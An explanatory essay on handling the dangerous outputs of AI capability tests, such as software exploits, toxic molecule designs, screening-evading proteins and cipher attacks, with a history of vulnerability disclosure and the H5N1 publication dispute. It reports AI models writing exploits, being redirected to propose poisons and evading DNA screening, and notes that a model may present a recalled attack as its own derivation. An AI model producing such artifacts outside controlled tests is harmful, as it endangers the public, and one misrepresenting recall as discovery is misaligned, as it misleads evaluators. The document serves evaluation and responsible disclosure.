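# Handling exploits, toxic designs and other dangerous outputs of AI capability tests

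## What a test no expert has passed can produce

AI developers, public institutes, contractors and university teams test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. In the simplest tests, the evaluator sets problems with known answers and counts how many the system gets right. Other tests require the system to do something no human expert has done, such as finding an unreported flaw in software that millions of people use. These above-expert tasks have no answer key, but the evaluator can check a solution once the system produces one.

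When an AI system passes a test that no expert has passed, it produces an artifact, something dangerous that did not exist or that nobody knew of before the test. In computer security, the artifact is often an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw in a computer system to gain something that system should forbid. In chemistry it may be the design of a poisonous molecule, in biology the sequence of an altered toxin, and in cryptography a method for recovering secret keys. The evaluator then has to decide what to do with the artifact.

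### Why evaluators set unsolved problems

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its new Claude Mythos Preview on zero-days, security flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using zero-days. The model scored so close to the maximum on the company's older tests that they no longer measured much. It may also succeed on a published flaw by recalling the solution from its training data.

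Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* supports the first reason. It observed that models were scoring close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people used that April, which hid Mythos Preview's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in writing exploits. A saturated test needs a harder replacement, but that replacement need not be unsolved. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote in May that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough at the time of the April release. Two academic benchmarks had appeared since, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and both use flaws that developers have already patched.

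The main reason to use unsolved tasks is that a model may remember the solution to a solved one, which is hard to rule out. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 191 cryptographic schemes to break, 49 of which had published practical attacks. On one of these, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its working that known attacks existed but that it had to start from first principles. A model that knows such attacks exist may present a recalled attack as a derivation. As a control, the team included AIMer, a signature scheme. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. None of six models reproduced the central method of that attack, though four recovered the secret by simpler means when given more data. The team treats this result as only suggestive.

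Carlini and colleagues say that the discovery of a zero-day "must be genuine". This is true of the vulnerability itself, since no training text can contain one that nobody had found, but it's less clear that the technique was new. Fluri and colleagues, whose models also found attacks that appear to be new, concede that the models may have been exposed to related analyses.

### Solving and checking

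Anyone can grade an unsolved task if checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, the code to a combination lock may take days to find but only a second to try.

Memory-safety flaws, a large class of software flaws, let a program read or write memory that it should leave alone. A tool called a sanitizer detects them by adding checks that crash the program and print an error report when a forbidden access occurs. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), the AI system sends a candidate input to a server. The server copies it into a fresh container, a sealed software environment with no network, and runs the program there under memory and time limits. It reports back only whether the input caused a qualifying crash and how many distinct crashes the system has found so far. Time-outs and memory leaks don't count. After the session, a separate verifier replays every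 saved input. This kind of check is very reliable. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 flaws found with an earlier model to the makers of the Firefox browser, and every one turned out to be real.

Something similar is possible in cryptography. Fluri and colleagues put the secret key in one container and the AI system in another, and let the system ask only the questions that the formal definition of security allows. The system must submit a script that wins the security game on its own, and the verifier runs the script again with new secrets. In games where a blind guess wins half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds. Guessing would achieve this about 0.13% of the time (1,351 of the 2<sup>20</sup> equally likely outcomes).

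The easy check no longer works when nobody can run the answer or when running it shows nothing unusual. A login page that lets people in without a password, for example, causes no forbidden memory access, and Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect validation for logic flaws like this. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has the same limit for web and concurrency flaws.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results that differed widely in how hard they were to check. Mythos Preview found a faster attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The researchers could run the HAWK attack and watch it recover keys at the smallest key size. The AES attack needs the encryptions of about 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, which nobody will ever collect. The model found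 the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The two said they were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker.

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues described redirecting a drug-design model towards poisons. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, some with predicted toxicity above that of known chemical-warfare agents. Nobody synthesised any of them. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily the model could be redirected but did not prove that the particular molecules were toxic. A predicted toxicity score is one program's estimate. Only making and testing the substance would confirm it, and nobody should attempt that.

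### When the evidence is the hazard

When an evaluator claims that an AI system found a zero-day vulnerability, the evidence is the flaw itself, and more convincing evidence is also more useful to an attacker. A vague description proves little, while a working exploit proves the claim but also works on every machine that still has the flaw.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his scheme, includes specific data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, general ideas without any detail, and drawing attention to something already public. An exploit file is a data hazard. The news that a drug-design model will also propose poisons is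 an idea hazard, and it stays in circulation after someone deletes the list of molecules.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard requires the information to be true. Some of the predicted poisons are probably harmless, and their structures would not meet that definition. But the evaluator cannot safely find out which ones are harmless, so it is sensible to guard the whole list as though every prediction were right.

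### The order of decisions

The evaluator has to arrange containment before the test begins, because the artifact exists as soon as the system succeeds. Carlini and colleagues ran each search in a container cut off from the internet and from other systems. The evaluator should then verify the result before telling anyone outside, since false reports waste the time of the software's maintainers, who are often unpaid volunteers.

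Evaluators also need to know how severe a flaw is, because a confirmed crash may be harmless. *Revelio* (2026) describes a crash that breaks a program's internal rules without opening any route for an attacker. Cheng and colleagues similarly distinguish an exploit from a proof of concept, the smallest demonstration that a flaw is real, which shows that someone can reach the flaw but not that they could do damage with it. The surest way to learn whether a flaw is exploitable is to build the exploit, but that creates a more dangerous artifact. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system after reading the source code if the model had not produced a working attack.

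Whom to notify depends on who can act, which for software is the maintainer. Anthropic told the designers of HAWK about the attack in June 2026 and published it on July 28. A biological threat has no maintainer, so *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes notifying the company that trained the model. Under that proposal, biologists would train "spotter" models to recognise specific threats that the biologists have never published. The spotters would read test transcripts in a secure setting, and the company would be notified of any match. This would check a dangerous idea without an experiment. However, the spotters would catch only threats that a biologist had already thought of, and they could be targets for theft because they would contain secret information about those threats.

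After notification, the evaluator must decide whether to keep the artifact. A copy lets the evaluator test a repair and prove the claim later, but it can leak for as long as it exists. Publication comes last because what is safe to print depends on the earlier steps. In practice, the steps overlap. Anthropic consulted outside academics to confirm its cipher results, so more people had to learn of the results before verification was complete.

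### Four kinds of artifact

These decisions are easiest for software, where flaws can usually be repaired, though repairs take effect slowly. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes the "patch gap", the period when a fix exists but many systems haven't installed it. A flaw in this period is called an N-day, and the published patch helps attackers find it.

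With proteins, the repair is made to the screening software rather than to the design itself. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known sequences of concern, but *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this method can miss a hazardous sequence that looks unlike the known ones. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* recounts a test by Wittmann and colleagues in which AI-redesigned versions of certain proteins got past at least one screening tool in every case. A software patch then flagged 97% of them. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, current screening software often misses designs with little resemblance to anything in nature.

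| Artifact | Who could fix it | Does a fix end the hazard? | Safe verification | Cost of producing it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit | The maintainer or vendor | Only on systems that install the update | Replay in an isolated container | Low: Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs against one operating system |
| Toxic small molecule | Nobody | No fix exists; treaties and controls restrict people, not the chemistry | None beyond computer prediction | Very low: a few hours of computing for thousands of candidates |
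| Redesigned protein | Makers and users of DNA-screening software | Partly: better screening blocks most orders where companies use it | Run the sequence through screening software offline, which tests detection and not toxicity | Computation alone, with existing design models |
| Attack on a cipher | Designers and standards bodies, then everyone who uses the cipher | Yes for a proposal they withdraw; only after years for a deployed cipher | Run it against a fresh key where possible; otherwise experts check the mathematics | About $100,000 for each of Anthropic's two attacks |

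The toxic molecule may pose less practical danger than its ranking as the worst of the four suggests, a ranking based on its having no fix and costing almost nothing. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that a novel agent used as a weapon still falls under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It adds that routes to the older agents are partly published, so a poisoner would find those easier than inventing a new synthesis. Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the original demonstration, so he is unlikely to be dismissing the danger lightly.

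The danger of a broken cipher is harder to judge because the known cases have been mild. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and the independent *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) confirms that no standard had adopted it and nobody had deployed it. Samaa TV, in *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*, reported that its developer withdrew it; doubling the key size would have repaired it but made it less efficient than its rivals. A practical attack on a widely used cipher would be more serious. Fluri and colleagues note that one break defeats every system built on the cipher at once, possibly including past ones, and that replacing the cipher in hardware and protocols takes years. Anthropic asks what researchers should do with such a result but does not answer.

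Secrecy offers limited protection because someone else can independently find the same flaw or design. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical path. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, two models separately found the same unpublished attack on the SpoC scheme. Even if an evaluator deletes an artifact, anyone with a comparable model and budget may produce it again.

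### Targets that avoid a live hazard

An evaluator can avoid much of this by choosing a different target. The oldest substitute is a deliberately planted flaw, like those used in hacking competitions. The grader knows exactly what the flaw is, and no one outside the test is at risk. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that experts have missed in years of review.

Tests can use real code if they are built on flaws that have since been patched. *CyberGym* (2025) uses such flaws, ExploitBench takes 41 from the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and ExploitGym has 898 from several sources. The drawbacks are that models may remember the flaws from their training data and that they get some help a real attacker would lack. ExploitGym gives the system a description of the flaw, and its standard runs switch off several defences. Using recent flaws partly solves the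 memory problem. The updated SCONE-bench, which has models steal simulated funds from financial programs on a blockchain, uses only the 12 cases reported after the tested models' training data ended. More of these cases will be in the training data of each new generation of models.

Cryptographers weaken the target instead. AES scrambles a message in ten or more rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer. The best attacks on five, six and seven rounds take roughly 2<sup>16</sup>, 2<sup>40</sup> and 2<sup>100</sup> steps. Fluri and colleagues cite these figures to warn that one extra round can turn an easy problem into a hopeless one, so success on a weakened version may reveal little about the full cipher. Each model they tested also had eight or nine successes that came from mistakes made in weakening the schemes. The team also attacked real schemes at full strength, mostly ones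 that had failed to win NIST competitions. These targets are realistically difficult and few people depend on them, but many had received little scrutiny. Of the 14 schemes broken at full strength, ten were broken through coding errors, two through gaps in the specification and only two through flaws in the design.

In biology and chemistry, substitute tasks are often the only lawful option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that studying how much AI helps with weapons could itself breach national security law or the weapons treaties, so researchers measure how much it helps with harmless tasks such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. They must then judge how far skill at those tasks carries over to weapons, and the report lists the missing evidence as one cause of the wide uncertainty about the risk.

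A substitute can still leave the evaluator with something dangerous. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) based its tasks on flaws that developers had already fixed, and also ran each submitted input on the fully patched program. Some inputs crashed that version too. Two of the crashes came from zero-days in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the researchers developed one into an exploit that took full control of the running program. Chrome's reward scheme paid them $20,000 for it.

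## Software disclosure and automated bug finding, 1988 to 2025

The researchers who took over Chrome's JavaScript engine while building SEC-bench Pro could send their exploit to Google, which accepts reports from strangers, checks them and pays for the serious ones. Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products argued for decades before such arrangements became normal. AI evaluators now borrow these arrangements, though some of these rest on the assumption that flaws are found slowly and that a report is hard to turn into an attack.

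### Secrecy and full disclosure

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The administrators trying to stop it had no common place to share what they knew. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC took reports of flaws in confidence, passed them to the vendor (the company or group that supplies the software), and published an advisory once a fix was ready.

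Many people who found flaws lost patience with reporting them privately, because a vendor could ignore a report for as long as it liked. From 1993 they could publish flaws in full on a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with working exploit code. Supporters of full disclosure argued that attackers probably knew about a flaw already and that administrators could defend only against flaws they had heard of. They also thought that vendors acted only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that publication helped attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves. Neither side had good data on how often attackers knew about a flaw before it was published, or on how quickly vendors would fix one without public pressure.

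As a compromise, CERT/CC decided in 2000 that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. This is coordinated disclosure with a fixed window. The people who can repair the flaw hear about it privately first, and everyone else hears later, on a date the vendor does not control. Some people use "coordinated disclosure" only when the vendor alone chooses the date.

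### Whether publication speeds repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether public disclosure affects how soon vendors release patches. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared flaws that became public before a patch existed with flaws that only the vendor knew about.

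*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source vendors patched sooner than closed-source ones, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner than mild ones. They were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better communication with them and sent a useful analysis with each report.

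The raw data look less favourable. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used the team's records for 2001 to 2003 to plot the share of flaws still unpatched over time, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But such curves do not adjust for differences between flaws. If finders tended to report the worst flaws privately to CERT/CC, vendors would patch them quickly because they were severe and because CERT/CC was involved, and secrecy would seem to help. A statistical model can correct for such differences only as far as the records describe them. The team's study is reasonable evidence that publication speeds repairs, but 29 days is one estimate from the software industry of twenty years ago.

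The study also measured publication itself, not the threat of publication that a deadline creates. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* analyzes that threat with a theoretical model in which a public body sets the protected period before disclosure and a vendor then decides when to release a patch. A vendor has reason to delay if its customers bear most of the losses from an attack, and a shorter protected period makes delay more expensive. The longest record of how vendors respond to real deadlines comes from a team at Google.

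### Project Zero's ninety days

Google announced Project Zero in July 2014 as a team that would look for flaws in any vendor's widely used software. Before then, its researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). The new team told vendors in its first message that if they had no patch after 90 days, it would publish the technical details anyway.

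Project Zero adjusted the rule several times. In February 2015, after one vendor's monthly patch release had fallen two days past a deadline, the team began allowing 14 extra days to vendors that committed to a fix within that time. The original rule also allowed the details to come out as soon as a patch did, so a fast patch exposed users who had not yet installed it. In January 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even when the patch came early. In 2021 it moved to the present rule, which it calls "90+30" and which gives vendors 90 days to produce a patch and then users 30 more to install it.

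If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, the team could publish the details that day under the original rule, on day 90 under the 2020 rule and on day 77 under the 2021 rule. If the vendor misses the deadline and has no extension, the team publishes on day 90 under all three rules. The vendor gets only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team now also publishes a brief notice that the flaw exists, a practice it has been trying out since 2025.

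Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. About one fix in eight arrived during the extension, which suggests that vendors plan their work around the deadline. The team made ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors.

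These figures have no comparison group, since Project Zero gives every vendor the same deadline. The team also acknowledges that some vendors have handled its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline, which may explain part of the success. To that extent, the deadline got Project Zero's reports handled sooner without speeding up repairs overall, and this advantage would disappear if everyone set deadlines. Project Zero hopes that vendors would instead respond by ranking flaws by their overall impact and putting more people on repairs.

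Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that a typical report covers only one link in the chain of flaws an attacker needs, and that turning it into a practical attack takes much more work. Anyone able to do that work could usually find another flaw to use. The team publishes proof-of-concept code for the same reason, but concedes that complete exploit chains are different. The argument is sensible for human attackers, but it assumes that developing an exploit takes a lot of work. That assumption is much weaker after the April 2026 tests by Carlini and colleagues, in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits itself.

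Before publishing a flaw, Project Zero by default tells only the vendor or open-source project responsible for the fix, and refuses to tell other organisations, including those the flaw affects. It has seen wider sharing increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches and lead to arbitrary decisions about who is included. If the vendor decides not to fix the flaw, the team publishes the details with its assessment of the vendor's response. A vendor that wrongly dismisses a report must therefore defend that decision in public, and the team has seen vendors check reports more carefully as a result.

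### Automatic reports: OSS-Fuzz and syzbot

Project Zero's researchers write each report by hand. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail, produces far too many failures to report by hand. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. *CyberGym* reports that OSS-Fuzz has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 projects.

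A project joins OSS-Fuzz by supplying instructions for building its code and small test programs that pass inputs to it. Google's machines then run the fuzzer. When an input crashes the program, the system checks whether the crash is new, cuts the input down to the part that causes the crash and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the fault. According to OSS-Fuzz, the system then files the report automatically and copies in the project's owners. After a developer changes the code, the system runs the saved input again and, if the program no longer crashes, adds a comment and closes the report.

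Only a project's members can read a new OSS-Fuzz report. OSS-Fuzz (2022) warned one project that the report would become public automatically after 90 days without a patch. OSS-Fuzz's *Bug disclosure guidelines* give projects a 14-day extension if they name a release date before the deadline, and move any deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day. If the fix comes first, the report becomes public at the same time as the fix, so users don't get the extra month that Project Zero allows them to install it.

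The service has always made work for volunteers. Google (2017) reported early on that the fuzzer had found over 300 cases in which a program ran too long or used up its memory, and that developers had fixed about three quarters of them. Not every project considers these bugs, but Google asked for fixes because such failures stop the fuzzer from reaching more interesting ones. It also offered projects money for taking part and making the fixes.

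Automatic checks are less reliable for repairs than for flaws. A crash proves that something is wrong, but a patch that stops the crash has only been shown to work against one input. *CyberGym*, whose tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, found 17 incomplete patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two AI repair tools a set of planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. For 53 flaws, the first tool produced patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's own tests, but human reviewers rejected 20 of these patches. For the second tool, they rejected 26 of 57. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. Others broke something that the project's tests did not cover, such as the colours at the edge of an image.

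OSS-Fuzz has since begun sending patches as well as reports. According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, the service tests each AI-written patch in isolation, and Google's engineers review it before the maintainer sees it. Google describes this review as temporary. The rejection rates Zhang and colleagues found are a reason to keep it, though those rates come from older tools.

Google also runs syzbot, which has fuzzed the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, since 2017. Syzbot sends most of its reports to the kernel's public mailing lists and posts them on a public web page, often with a small program that reproduces the crash. These reports need no disclosure deadline because they are public from the start. Developers reply by email to say which change fixes the problem, or to have syzbot test a proposed patch.

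Public reporting suits the Linux kernel better than it would suit most software. Syzbot has reported thousands of crashes, and responsibility for the code is spread across many developers, so private reporting would first require deciding whom to trust with each crash. Kernel developers have also long treated security flaws as ordinary bugs to fix in the open. But attackers can also read the reports, some of which stay open for months.

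### DARPA's two competitions

Researchers who want to measure automated hacking rather than fix open-source code can avoid using real flaws. DARPA did so in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended with a final in August 2016. Seven systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had built for such research. DECREE had its own file format and only seven system calls, which are the requests a program can make of its operating system. Its programs would not run on Windows or Linux, so exploits that won points were useless elsewhere.

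The systems themselves were not confined in this way, and the company that built the winner, Mayhem, went on to sell it as a tool for testing ordinary software. Success on small programs written for a contest also did not show how well a system would cope with millions of lines of code built up over decades.

DARPA switched to real code for its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that used large language models to find and repair flaws in open-source projects without human help. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelled them on past N-days (publicly known vulnerabilities) and inserted them into copies of real projects. Zhang and colleagues explain that this kept the models from recalling answers from their training data.

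The code around the planted flaws was real and contained real flaws too. The organisers planned for this by including eight challenges, of the 48 scored in the final, that had no planted flaw and were only for finding zero-days. Each team's system ran in an isolated network from which it could reach only the competition's servers, the components needed to build the software and the language models. DARPA (2024) announced that in the August 2024 semifinal the systems found one real bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that it went to the developers under SQLite's own rules for bug reports. The systems found many more real bugs in the final a year later.

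| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 by DARPA's count, 25 by Zhang and colleagues' |

The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, then corrected it to 63. The teams found 54 of these and patched 43, which is 68% of the flaws planted and about 80% of those found. The announcement incorrectly gives 68% as the share of found flaws that the teams patched.

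The two counts of real flaws come from different dates. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Twelve were in Java programs and six in C, including one that the program's maintainers had found and patched independently. The teams had supplied 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the competition's database, counted 25 flaws in ten projects and 12 patches. It isn't always obvious whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and nine of the 25 flaws are in one PDF library, so a stricter or looser counting rule could easily change the total.

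Most of the 25 look fairly mild. In fourteen, a Java program runs out of memory or of the space it uses to track nested function calls, which can stop a service but doesn't by itself let anyone take control of it. Only two are listed as buffer overflows, the kind of memory error that attackers have traditionally turned into exploits. The list gives the type of each crash but not whether it is exploitable, so a few of the others may be worse than they look.

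Kudu Dynamics, a contractor that helped run the competition, coordinated the private reports so that maintainers would not hear about the same flaw from seven competing teams. It worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews for open-source projects, and with Ada Logics, a security firm. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, DARPA's slides announcing the results, gave the number of real flaws by programming language. DARPA withheld other details about them until disclosure was complete.

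The scoring rules also helped keep the reports useful. A working patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score, slightly at first and then more steeply as its accuracy fell. Theori finished third but would have come second without a 16.3-point penalty.

Even so, the raw output was very repetitive. The seven systems submitted 2,519 proofs of concept in the final, but the organisers counted only 241 after setting aside duplicates. One system made more than 1,200 for a single planted flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

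The systems also struggled to show that a report was false. The organisers sent out 13 alerts like those from code-checking tools, five of them wrong. Teams that accepted an alert only when it matched a crash of their own had no way to reject a wrong one. Among the teams that used a language model to judge the alerts, the best two got ten and nine of the 13 right. At that accuracy, an evaluator would have to check the list before sending it to maintainers.

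The competition's tasks included a small number of genuine zero-days, which the organisers had come across while preparing the challenges or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings. Real flaws make the tasks more realistic, but other organisers should be more cautious about using them. Anyone who wants to keep a real flaw as a test question has a reason to delay reporting it, because a public patch would give away the answer.

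### The first finds by language models

Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge combined language models with fuzzers and other tools, so it was hard to tell which component was responsible for a find. This was clearer with Big Sleep, an AI system built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It reads code, runs programs and tests guesses about where a flaw might be. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite. The team had given it recent code changes and asked it to look for flaws similar to ones developers had already fixed.

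The researchers reported the flaw in October, and the SQLite developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. No ordinary users were exposed. The team then tried to find the flaw again by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This suggests that the model had found a flaw that fuzzers tend to miss, though a longer run or a better test program might have found it.

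In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that its AI system Big Sleep had found in open-source software. Big Sleep had also reproduced each flaw, and a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them. Google published a list of the affected projects but held back the technical details until fixes were available. This was close to Project Zero's usual practice, except that an AI system did the researcher's work of finding the flaws.

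Unlike Big Sleep, which was looking for new flaws, *CyberGym* came across some while testing whether AI systems could reproduce known ones. In its main task, an AI system gets an old version of a program and a description of a flaw that developers have since fixed, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. As in SEC-bench Pro, the grader also runs the input on the patched program, which a correct answer should not crash.

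Some inputs crashed the patched program too, either because the patch was incomplete or because the input had triggered a different flaw. The researchers ran these inputs on the latest version of the program to see which flaws remained. They found ten zero-days this way, in addition to the 17 incomplete patches. They then had the AI systems search 431 projects without any description of a flaw, which yielded 25 more zero-days. The researchers report a total of 34, although these two figures add up to 35.

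The team reported all of the zero-days to the maintainers. At the time of writing, maintainers had patched ten, and four had received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known flaws. More than two thirds were still unpatched, a much poorer record than Project Zero's, though the comparison isn't quite fair because some of the reports may have been recent and *CyberGym* gives no figure for how many were serious. But Project Zero often suggests a patch and helps to test it, and many of its reports go to companies with paid security staff. A university team that writes to dozens of volunteer projects cannot count on the same response. The benchmark's successor, *CyberGym-E2E*, asks the AI system for a patch as well as a proof of concept, across 920 known flaws in 139 projects. A patch gives the maintainer something to start from, if somebody has checked it.

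### What AI evaluators can take over

AI evaluators can follow the basic sequence of coordinated disclosure: confirm the flaw, report it privately to whoever can fix it, give a disclosure date in the first message and keep to it. The sequence works the same way whether a human or a machine found the flaw. Evaluators can also prepare each report as OSS-Fuzz does, by removing duplicates and shortening the triggering input. Both steps save maintainers work, and AI systems produce duplicates in large numbers.

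Before a test begins, evaluators should also appoint someone to handle disclosure, as DARPA did. *CyberGym* and the AI Cyber Challenge both found real flaws that nobody had planted, and running each successful input on the latest version of the program takes little effort. An evaluator who skips this step may unknowingly store zero-days and later publish them as benchmark data.

The 90-day deadline is harder to transfer. Project Zero had reported about 2,100 flaws by July 2025, or fewer than 200 a year, spread over many vendors. Ninety days is reasonable for one flaw, but much less so for a volunteer who receives fifty reports in the same week and may be unable to tell which of them matter. If the evaluator then publishes the unfixed flaws, most of the harm falls on users who had no part in the delay. An evaluator with a large batch could send the severe flaws first and the others at a rate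 the project agrees to, which would delay some repairs but make the deadline feasible for maintainers.

OSS-Fuzz handled many more flaws than Project Zero, but under easier conditions. Its projects had normally agreed to take part, and nearly every report consisted of an input, a crash and an automatic test of the repair. An AI evaluator often sends findings to people who did not ask for them. Those findings may include logic flaws, for which a person has to confirm both the problem and the fix.

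Automatic publication also depended on the report containing nothing much worse than a crashing input. If an evaluator files a working exploit in a system like OSS-Fuzz's, the system will publish it on day 90 unless someone intervenes. It would be safer to put only the smallest proof of concept in the report and store the exploit separately, so that publishing the report does not release the exploit. Syzbot's practice of reporting in public from the start is even less suitable. It might work for clearly minor crashes, but an AI evaluator would first have to establish that a crash was minor, and by then it could just as well have written to the maintainer.

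None of these rules covers the tool that finds the flaws. DARPA required its finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four of the seven did so on the day of the results. DARPA still withheld the details of the real flaws from its slides that day because maintainers had not finished dealing with them. Yet anyone could download one of the four systems, run it on the same projects and perhaps find the same flaws. The seven teams together had spent about $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, and repeating one team's search on a few projects would cost far less. DARPA had good reasons for the release, since defenders also needed the tools, but it could have waited until the maintainers had their patches.

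## Withheld biology papers and computer-designed toxic molecules, 2011 to 2022

DARPA could withhold details of real software flaws for a few months while maintainers wrote patches. Biologists and chemists who produce something dangerous often have no fix to wait for. If they withhold the details, they must decide who may see them, who will keep them and when the secrecy should end. Two disputes in biology, one over an influenza virus and one over a toxin, raised these questions years before AI systems were designing molecules.

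### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers most often use in place of people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. Both papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse.

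In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to print the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that this was only advice, because the board had no legal power over the journals. Since 1985, US policy had treated classification as the only way to restrict the results of federally funded basic research, so officials had no formal category between secret and public.

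The board argued that full publication would do more harm than good. The expected benefits were better vaccines and treatments and a chance to spot dangerous mutations early in wild and farmed birds, but the board did not think these justified giving everyone the method. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, its chair added that people with a legitimate need should still get the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the resulting plan, under which authorised researchers would see the full papers and everyone else the redacted versions.

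Opponents of redaction thought too many people needed the details. Bird flu is a problem for health officials in many countries, and the United States would have decided which of them could look for the mutations through its list of approved readers. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. *One Study, Two Paths* adds the concern that controlling such research could damage cooperation under the treaty banning biological weapons.

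A few days after the letter, the US government asked the board to consider revised papers with more information about how the altered viruses spread. Fouchier's team clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board decided that the work was less dangerous than it had seemed and recommended publishing both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

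The new data were only part of the reason. The board had recommended restricted access before anyone had agreed to provide it. Ken Berns, a board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction had proved unworkable because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency wanted to run one.

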